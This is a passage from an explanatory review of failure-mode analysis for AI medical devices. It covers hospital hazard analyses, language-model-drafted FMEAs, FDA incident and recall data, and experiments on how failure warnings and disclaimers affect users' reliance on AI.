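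In practice, team members often disagree by much more than one point. The UK team members separately rated 34 failure modes on ten-point scales, and for half of the failure modes their ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale. They then agreed on scores at a meeting. In the 2010 study, the group's agreed severity scores differed significantly from the average of its members' scores, so the score depends on how the team reaches it.

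Tied scores, like those for missed fractures and delays in the hip example, are also common. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ten-point ratings produce only 120 different scores, and 24 combinations produce a score of 60.

At the UK centre, treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st out of 36 failures. The top-ranked failure, coaching patients in how to breathe when they don't need it, scored 400 with a severity of 5. The wrong-patient failure's low rank is partly justified, because identity checks make it rare and easy to catch. But a team that works down from the top may never ask whether those checks still work. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to write the three ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first. This moves the wrong-patient failure into the top four and shows why it is there. Shebl and colleagues doubt that teams need to turn potential failures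 into numbers at all.

None of these studies shows whether highly ranked failures later cause more harm. The antibiotic teams gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10, whereas the people who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams may have rated the worst outcome they could imagine, while the reporters rated what had happened to one patient, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the teams exaggerated.

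Frequencies are easier to check, but only for common failures. At the German hospital, experts expected missing or wrongly drawn organ outlines several times a year. Staff reported them 68 times in 15 months, which was enough to raise the occurrence rating. The other failure modes had too few reports to correct their ratings.

### The closest test on an AI system

The closest thing to such a test on an AI system also comes from radiotherapy. A German hospital introduced a machine that uses AI to outline the organs on each day's scan and then computes a new treatment plan while the patient lies on the table. Before the hospital first used it, a team listed 122 failure modes. A year later, *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared the analysis with 126 irregularities staff had recorded, 66 of them in treatments that used the daily replanning.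 Routine checks had caught most of these before they could affect a patient.

Many of the failures the team had anticipated occurred or nearly occurred, but there were also failures it had not anticipated. For example, the treatment area could just fit the machine's field on the planning day but be too long for it on a later day, after the patient's anatomy had shifted. The machine could not add a second field, so the new plan was unusable. This failure came from an interaction between the patient, the plan and a limit of the machine, without any single part of the system breaking.

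The ranking of failure modes changed more than the list itself. Only 7 of the 20 highest-ranked failure modes had been in the top 20 a year before. Wrong target outlines from the software rose to 19th after staff recorded 24 cases in which the suggested outline was inadequate. The comparison isn't exact, because the team changed its rating scale, merged some entries and reduced some of the original risks between the two rankings. Even so, a hospital working only from the first ranking would have spent much of its effort on the wrong failures.

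*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 such analyses, collected 300 failure modes from them, and looked for matching reports in two incident databases. It found only two relevant reports, and the analyses had already covered both. Pooling lists from several hospitals probably fills gaps, but two reports are far too few to show this.

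No published study appears to have compared a hazard analysis of a chatbot, an AI scribe or an AI agent with the failures that followed. The percentages from hospital care can't substitute for such a study, because staff had given those antibiotics for years, while an AI product may have no history. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) concludes from its review that FMEA becomes speculative for new technologies. But AI developers have the advantage of being able to run a model on thousands of test cases before release, which nobody can do with a hospital ward.

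The procedure has the same weakness when an AI team uses it. A few people try to imagine what could go wrong, within a boundary that somebody drew beforehand, and then multiply their guesses. Their first list probably won't contain a much larger share of the eventual failures than the 42 to 66 per cent found in hospitals.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

A language model can suggest failure modes in minutes, so several groups have tested whether it can find ones that a hazard analysis missed. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the software twice and found 68 failure modes in one type of treatment and 290 in the wider workflow. Team members then asked four language models,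 including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to suggest more.

The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Most were minor, but three exceeded the team's threshold for high risk. In all three, people assumed that someone else, or the software, had checked the plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, though they said their own procedures already guarded against them.

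This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the models are better than another meeting would have been. At the warfarin clinic, a second workshop without any AI found 42 risks that the first had missed. One of the three high-risk findings, staff skipping a quality check, closely resembles a failure the experts had already listed, though Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different. Because they were looking only for new failure modes, they didn't measure how many of the experts' original 290 the models would have found unaided.

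The models were much worse at scoring. Their average risk priority number for the 79 failure modes was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they gave higher ratings for severity and for difficulty of detection. The models and experts also barely agreed on the order of the failures; if they had, the higher scores would have been harmless. The *concordance index*, which measures how often two rankings agree on which of two items comes first, was 0.53. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, which overstates it, since chance alone would give about 0.5.

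In the car industry, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had language models draft FMEAs from system diagrams and compared them with an expert's reference. The models were 70 to 90 per cent accurate at scoring and 92 per cent accurate at the easier task of reading the diagram, which meant identifying signals and classifying components. The abstract gives no accuracy figure for the failure modes themselves, and it reports that the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect failures.

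Fabricated references are another problem. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o and examines its answers to seven questions in detail. The suggested controls were plausible, but all seven answers contained fabrications, most often references to the wrong section of a guideline or to one that did not exist. These errors are worse than typos in a risk file because auditors use the references to check the reasoning.

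Gangopadhyay and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The models missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and wrote generic entries. Many of the tests also used published examples, which the models may have seen in training, so the results could overstate how well the models would perform on a confidential new device. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

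Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose comparing the models' drafts with experts' analyses of unpublished devices. That would remove the problem of training data, but the experts' lists are a doubtful standard when they miss a third or more of reported incidents. A model could score badly for including a real hazard that the experts had forgotten. A fairer test would be to file both lists before a product goes into use and compare them with the failures found in the following year. None of these studies did that.

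## What incident reports and recalls of AI medical devices show

Such a comparison needs a dependable record of failures in use. The closest thing in the United States is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, where the FDA publishes reports of problems with medical devices. Hundreds of devices that use machine learning are already subject to the FDA's reporting rules, so researchers can examine years of these reports.

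### What a report holds

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily. A report names the product, classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, gives one or more codes for the type of problem, and describes what happened in free text. It doesn't include how many times people used the device, so nobody can use the database to calculate a failure rate or compare two products fairly.

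The problem codes are too broad to identify most failure modes. In FDA counts for devices of all kinds, last updated in September 2026, the most common code was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 161,618 uses. A missed hip fracture, a false alarm and a thermometer that reads a degree too high would probably all get this code. Reporters chose "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 14,605 times.

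In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform that publishes reports on all the products it regulates, in real time instead of quarterly. The agency planned to replace MAUDE with it in May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. Faster publication will help people notice a cluster of events sooner, but it won't supply details that the reporter left out.

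### Most reports concern a few products

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. All the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports. A bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes had 319 reports, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. Even if each of the other 349 reports concerned a different device, more than half of the 823 devices would have no reports.

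Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. The 98 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories contain 776 reports, or 82 per cent. The reports are very concentrated by either measure.

A high number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a product is dangerous. People may use it more than other products, or its maker may report problems more diligently. Conversely, a remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

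The event types are unreliable too. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and according to the reports, the device was not to blame for either. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not the software.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked its date, and 30 per cent lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90 per cent lacked the location, 22 per cent the date and 13 per cent the occupation. Location matters especially for a model because its accuracy can change from one hospital to the next, as the hip fracture detector's did between Adelaide and Stanford.

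### How many reported problems came from the algorithm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices, dated from 2015 to October 2021. Sixteen per cent of the reports described harm, 4 per cent described near misses, and 66 per cent described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances. The analysis covered 25 devices, but one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports.

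Harm occurred in 43 cases. In 23 of these, the patient received extra X-rays, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. Two reports involved deaths. In one, an ultrasound user's own settings hid a leaking heart valve. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, which the manufacturer could not confirm.

The researchers attributed 82 per cent of the events, 218 in all, to problems getting data into the device. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm moving by itself or a part breaking. Only 15 involved flawed data that might have misled the algorithms, such as images with missing edges.

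Wrong results from the algorithm were the main problem in 25 reports, or 9 per cent. Without the reports on the mammography machine, the share could be as high as 25 of 82, or 30 per cent. Neither figure is a sound estimate for AI devices in general.

Problems with how people used the device made up only 7 per cent of the reports, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. Some of that difference may come from the reporting rules, because they cover some malfunctions that hurt nobody, whereas the maker may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

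In five of the use problems, people having a heart attack checked themselves with a consumer heart monitor, which showed a normal heart rhythm. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and its instructions included a warning about this. At least one person delayed seeking care because of the result. The manufacturer called these events user errors. A failure-mode file would list them as foreseeable misuse and the warning as a control that had failed.

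It is also unclear which devices count as "AI devices". In this analysis, the researchers excluded the blood glucose meters they found because the approval documents showed no sign of machine learning, but a glucose monitor is the second largest source of reports in Babic and colleagues' sample.

### Recalls and their causes

The most detailed recall study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, and half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

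Two other counts give broadly similar rates. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices, and MedTech Dive describes a study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University that covers 950.

| Study | Devices recalled | Leading cause or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 43 of 903 (4.8%) | Use that differed from what the maker expected, cited for 12 recalled devices |
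| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 40 of 691 (5.8%), recalled 113 times | Software, in 75% of recalls |
| Dai and colleagues, in MedTech Dive | 60 of 950 (6.3%), with 182 recall events | Diagnostic or measurement errors |

The causes look different partly because the studies classify them differently. A software fault can cause a measurement error, so one recall could belong in two of these rows. Ren and colleagues took problem codes from incident reports and from safety notices published in 18 European countries, instead of classifying the stated reasons for recalls, and checked which problems were more common among recalled devices. Devices with use problems had roughly three times the estimated rate of recall, but the 95 per cent interval ran from almost no difference to nearly eleven times the rate.

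Some recalls had little to do with machine learning. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* describes recalls for short battery life and a broken tilt mechanism, but also for wrong drug doses and for scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. In the cohort of 903, makers recalled 12.1 per cent of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone.

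Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report or safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, makers seem to discover many faults through their own tests or through complaints that never appear in the public databases.

### Whether clinical studies before approval predict fewer recalls

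Makers recalled 2.6 per cent of the devices with a reported clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent of those without one, and 7.2 per cent of those for which the information was missing. The groups may also differ in other ways that could affect recall rates, such as how many of their devices include hardware.

Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences and estimated the risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology device with no reported problems. The risk was 3.7 per cent with a clinical study, 4.9 per cent without one, and 5.4 per cent where that information was missing. The intervals were wide and overlapped almost completely, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit from clinical studies but do not establish one. Any difference might also arise because careful makers both carry out more studies and build better products.

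Studies described as "clinical" vary greatly in quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which analysed the same 903 devices, found a reported clinical study for 13 of the 43 that were recalled. Only four of those 13 studies gave details of their design, and only one gave results by sex. A study without results by sex could easily fail to reveal that a model is less accurate for women.

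In the study that MedTech Dive describes, about 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. A hospital that installs a new product should therefore review the product's file often during the first year or two, rather than wait for an annual review.

### When the software changes but the file does not

Li, Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that 44.9 per cent of the radiology AI devices they studied had undergone software version updates, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. An update might be a security patch that leaves the model unchanged, or it might replace the model. Unless the manufacturer says which, a hospital cannot know whether the evidence it has on file still applies.

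Updating a model is often the right thing to do. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that medical images change over time with new scanners, different patients and changes in disease, and that models perform badly when images change even slightly.

Suppose a maker releases version 2 of the hip fracture model halfway through the year and receives 60 reports of missed fractures in abnormal bone. If 50 concern version 1 and 10 concern version 2, the update probably helped, but if those numbers are reversed, it probably made the problem worse. Without version numbers in the reports, the maker couldn't tell which had happened. The maker also needs to know how many cases each version analyzed, because hospitals don't all install an update on the same day.

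A file tied to one version has to keep its old records, because overwriting the entry for version 1 would leave nowhere to put later reports about that version. When version 2 is released, someone should mark each record as retested, not yet retested or no longer applicable.

### Late and incomplete reports

Many adverse event reports arrive late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared when manufacturers learned of an event with when the FDA received the report. They analysed 4.43 million reports on devices of all kinds from September 2019 to December 2022.

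| Time from the maker's awareness to the FDA | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 15.5% |

The publisher's announcement, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total appears to include the 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies may report on time considerably more often than the average suggests.

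None of these figures is specific to AI, but if a maker retrains a model every three months, a report that takes more than 180 days will usually be about a version at least two updates old.

Some reports also combine many events. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a BMJ study of these summary reports. The FDA said it had ended summary reporting in 2019 but continued to allow it through unpublished exemptions. In 57 per cent of the summary reports, the maker described an event "without identified device or use problem". Another 11 per cent wrongly gave the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

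Grouping malfunction reports into summaries can remove the conditions that define a failure mode. A summary of 40 wrong results would help the hip model's maker only if it included how many of the patients had Paget's disease. Ren and colleagues classify 552 of the 903 AI devices they studied as eligible for summary reporting of certain malfunctions.

### Two readings of a low count

Very few reports involve software-only products. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 such reports between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

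AI products may have few incident reports because they seldom fail. Software has no moving parts that can injure a patient, and a doctor often checks its output. The recall rate of 2.1 per cent for standalone software is consistent with this explanation. More than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, but those devices are in a higher risk class than most AI products and should have serious recalls more often. Many AI products may also have few reports because few hospitals use them.

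The kinds of problem reported by staff and patients support the other reading, which is that people do not recognise the failures. A scanner arm that moves by itself is obvious to everyone in the room, and someone who doubts a glucose reading can test again. A missed finding on a scan is much harder to notice. In the analysis of 266 reports, the researchers searched for reports about software that detects blocked arteries in the brain and found none, although the FDA had warned doctors that they might be misunderstanding its intended use.

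People also fail to report events they do recognise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 per cent had encountered an adverse event with a medical device, but only 17 per cent had ever reported one. The results varied greatly between surveys, so the averages are rough.

The FDA does not rely on users to notice errors. In April 2026 it refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the agency rejected a broad claim about users' ability to detect performance problems.

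Studies of patients could show which interpretation is right, but few exist. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices whose evaluations had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For now, a low count is reasonable evidence that a widely used device rarely breaks down in obvious ways, but very weak evidence that it rarely gives wrong answers. A maker should not use a low count to lower the estimated probability of a missed finding in its risk file.

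### Failures that leave no event to report

Several failures of machine learning systems can be detected only by comparing many cases. Babic and colleagues point out that reporting rules designed around individual patients provide no way to report these failures.

| Failure | What staff are likely to see | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | A normal result, then perhaps a sicker patient days later | A second reading of randomly chosen cleared images |
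| Worse accuracy in one group | Occasional errors that look like any others | Separate error rates for each group |
| Wrong probabilities | Plausible percentages | Predicted rates compared with actual rates |
| Drift | A gradual change with no clear starting point | The same measurement repeated over time |
| Unstable answers | One result for each patient | Very similar cases run through the model |
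| Unhelpful output | Alerts that people have learned to ignore | A count of how often staff act on them |

Babic and colleagues illustrate wrong probabilities with a model that assigns an 80 per cent chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The model is clearly wrong about the group, but no single healthy patient proves this, because the model gave each patient a 20 per cent chance of being healthy.

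Worse accuracy in one group is similarly hard to see. Suppose a hospital treats 560 hip fractures a year, and its model finds only 75 per cent of fractures in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, but 95 per cent in everyone else. It will miss about 25 of the 504 fractures in the larger group and 14 of the 56 in the smaller one. Its overall sensitivity is 93 per cent, which looks close to what the maker promised. Even if staff reported all 39 misses, each report would describe an ordinary missed fracture. Anyone reading the reports would see the pattern only if they recorded the patient's group and the reader knew how many fractures each group had.

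To make such failures visible, Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions of use, and check for unstable answers and differences between groups. This would provide evidence that individual reports cannot. But a maker can report only the changes it knows about, and a hospital that replaces its X-ray machines may not think to tell its software supplier.

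### What the file needs for a report to match

Suppose the maker of the hip model receives a report that reads, "Software cleared hip; scan two days later showed fracture." The report could belong to the record on abnormal bone, the record on the threshold, or the displaced fracture item on the list of errors to watch. If the reporter adds that the patient had Paget's disease, it fits the record on abnormal bone. If the bone was otherwise normal and the hospital had never tested a local threshold, it more likely fits the record on the threshold.

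Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list of details that every AI incident report should contain. The second column below draws on their list, and the third gives the corresponding entries a file would need.

| Item | In the incident report | In the failure-mode file |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Product name and intended use | Every name under which the product is sold, and its FDA clearance number |
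| Version | Version that produced the output | Versions affected, with installation dates at each site |
| Setting and input | Department, and the state of the input | Trigger conditions that staff can recognise |
| Output | Result and stated uncertainty | The expected wrong output, and the threshold in use |
| Response | What the user did, and what followed | The control that should have caught the error |
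| Patient | Affected group and severity of harm | Groups tested, groups not tested, and the expected harm |
| Frequency | Whether the event has happened before | Number of uses, by version and by group |

The clearance number alone is not enough to find the relevant reports. The researchers who analysed the 266 reports found few linked to a clearance number, so they also had to search by manufacturer and device name. The file should also list the problem codes a reporter would probably choose, since a missed fracture may appear under a general code for incorrect results.

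Each record also needs the date it was first written, so that people can later tell whether the team foresaw a failure or added it after the first report. A maker could then repeat the radiotherapy test on an AI product by counting the share of new reports that match an existing record. The maker should keep the unmatched reports in the file too, because a second report with the same unexplained details may be the first sign of a new failure mode.

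## Experiments on telling users where a model fails

A failure-mode file can also change what users do, and so reduce harm before anyone has an incident to report. The hospital with the hip fracture model could use its record on abnormal bone to add the notice "misses fractures in abnormal bone" beside each result. Chatbots usually carry a much more general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes".

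A specific warning can help more than a general one because it tells people where to look. Suppose a model is wrong on 5 of every 100 scans and a doctor has time to check 10. If a general warning prompts the doctor to check 10 at random, the doctor will catch half an error on average. If a specific warning identifies a type of scan that makes up 10 of the 100 and includes 4 of the 5 errors, the doctor can catch 4 by checking those 10. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the doctor reading the warning, recognising the scans and checking them correctly.

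### Notes beside the difficult cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested specific notices on 225 online workers. The tasks were to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. A third of the workers worked alone, a third saw an AI's suggested answers, and a third saw the same suggestions plus a note beside each case of a type the AI often got wrong. In the bird task, for example, a note could give the rate at which the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker.

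Each person classified 30 items. The researchers made up the AI's answers, making 19 of the 20 correct for ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 correct for items with notes.

People who saw both the AI's suggestions and the notes did better than people working alone on reviews (95 per cent interval for the gain: 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). They did no better on satellite images, where people were already about 90 per cent accurate without help. To isolate the effect of the notes, they must be compared with people who saw the suggestions alone, and that overall difference was not significant in any task. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The notes helped most clearly on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the suggestions did worse than people without any AI, and adding the notes removed that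 loss.

In the fake-review task, the notes didn't help participants with the reviews they described. The AI was right on only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so participants could have been right on four in five by reversing its real-or-fake answer each time. They evidently didn't, and Cabrera and colleagues think they did not know whether to override the AI. A hospital's notice should therefore include an instruction, such as "ask a radiologist to read this hip now", as well as an error rate. Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping descriptions simple and covering only common or serious failures.

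Much of the improvement came from cases without notes, apparently because people relied more on the AI there. That reliance helped in the experiment because the notes covered the types of case behind seven of the AI's eight errors. Real lists usually have larger gaps, as the hospital hazard analyses showed. If users assume that an answer without a note is safe, an incomplete list could make them miss more of the unlisted failures. The experiment did not test a list with large gaps.

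### Lessons on when to rely on the model

Users can also learn the failure modes before they start work. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then wrote a rule describing each group. In each lesson, the user tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and looked at similar cases.

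The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each group tried to spot traffic lights in blurred photos of roads. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
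| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown beside the cases | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, both lessons and rules | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). They made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often revealed its uncertainty already, and because the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain. Showing the rules without lessons seemed to lower accuracy on the exam questions, though this could be due to chance.

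Everyone in the study, including people who had no lessons, first read a card similar to a model card. For traffic lights, it listed the AI's accuracy as 62 per cent on photos with one to four lights and 90 per cent on photos with more than five. People who had read this card and used the AI were still no more accurate than people working alone. Because everyone read the card, the study can't show whether it helped. But practice with feedback clearly added something that the written figures did not provide.

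Users can't be relied on to work out the failures for themselves. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, only half of the participants correctly described where the AI failed. That half performed better, though this may be because they were more capable or attentive.

### Explanations of biased models

Some developers hope that users will notice a failure if the software shows how it reached its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed fictional patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the heat map. The heat map's benefit of about 2 points with the biased model was not significant,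 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers had trained it to predict a patient's age but presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, which have nothing to do with pneumonia, but some clinicians still followed its diagnosis.

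However, the clinicians had to work out from the coloured bones in the heat maps that the model was responding to age. Nobody told them that it mistakes signs of age for pneumonia. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on heat maps, but it did not test whether a plain description of the failure mode would have worked.

In another study, an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates this study among the more reliable in its review.

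General training doesn't fully protect doctors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult an error-free version. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

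### "AI can make mistakes"

The most direct test of a general warning found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. The students then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their answer 15.9 per cent of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3 per cent without one.

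The paper's title overstates its result. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds that a student changed their answer or more than doubled them. Few students in either group followed the advice, so the warning could not have reduced that number by much. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so a student who changed their answer was not necessarily making a mistake.

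*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a somewhat better result from a disclaimer. The researchers asked 400 online workers to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants answered, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had deliberately made a mix of good and bad, and answered again. The disclaimer, a reminder to verify the information, helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars.

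The other two designs were more elaborate and did less well. One highlighted words the model was less certain of. The other left the final answer out of the advice, so people had to work it out themselves. On the logic questions, both made people reject more bad advice, but people also tended to reject more good advice. None of the three designs significantly improved final accuracy on either task, and people in some conditions became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

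Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that is always shown. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence of this in medicine, where clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and doctors have become less responsive to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies.

More detail about risks makes people more wary, but it may not help them judge when to be wary. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation. The 500 participants, all American adults, then gave their views on using language models for health information. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a moderate difference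 (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones.

The cards did not increase people's confidence in deciding when to use a language model. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. Many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. That is unsurprising, since a card about invented facts describes a kind of error without identifying the questions on which a particular model makes it. Zhou and colleagues note that confidence differs from good judgment, and they did not measure what people did afterwards.

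### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A system can also warn users in individual answers by expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some types of uncertainty information have helped people rely on a model appropriately and others have not.

A model's stated uncertainty can't help users when a wrong answer sounds certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65 per cent of the time. It combined that figure with each model's rate of overconfidence to estimate how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer. The estimate was nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models may express confidence more accurately, but when they are confidently wrong, users still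 have no cue.

The software can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of expressing doubt. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it partly reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions. But the clinicians also missed more diagnoses and undertreated more patients than they did without AI. This happened because of how they reacted to learning that the model had withheld a prediction, not because the model withheld the wrong ones. Only clinicians new to AI had this problem.

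This matters for the hip model, which is meant to give no result for abnormal bone. A doctor might find the missing result mildly reassuring, so the screen should display an instruction to wait for the radiologist, and the hospital should check that doctors follow it.

### Long lists, hidden conditions and new versions

Suppose the hospital simply puts up a notice about abnormal bone. The hip record expects five or six missed fractures a year in such bone. If staff recognise the abnormality half the time, remember the notice in 80 per cent of those cases and then get the hip read correctly in 90 per cent, the notice will prevent

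0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

of the misses, or about two a year. These percentages are illustrative, but Paget's disease can be subtle, so recognition could well be the weakest step. Cabrera and colleagues' participants did not need to recognise or remember anything, because each note appeared beside the right case. Mozannar and colleagues' participants did have to remember their lessons, but only until the end of the session.

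A long list of failure descriptions is harder to remember. Cabrera and colleagues described two groups of difficult cases per task, and Mozannar and colleagues taught at most ten rules. Neither study varied the number, so neither shows how many a user can handle. A patient-facing chatbot's file might contain hundreds of descriptions. Software could display only the relevant one, but if it can recognise when a description applies, it can often do something more reliable than warn the user, such as send the case to a specialist.

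Updating a model can make a correct description of its failures harmful. Suppose doctors have learned to reject a model's answers on one type of scan, where it is right 20 per cent of the time, and a new version is right 95 per cent of the time. If they keep rejecting its answers, 19 of every 20 they reject will be correct. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each version. In their review and bird tasks, participants who had descriptions became more accurate over 30 cases. But the AI stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test how quickly people unlearn an old rule, which may take longer than learning a new one.

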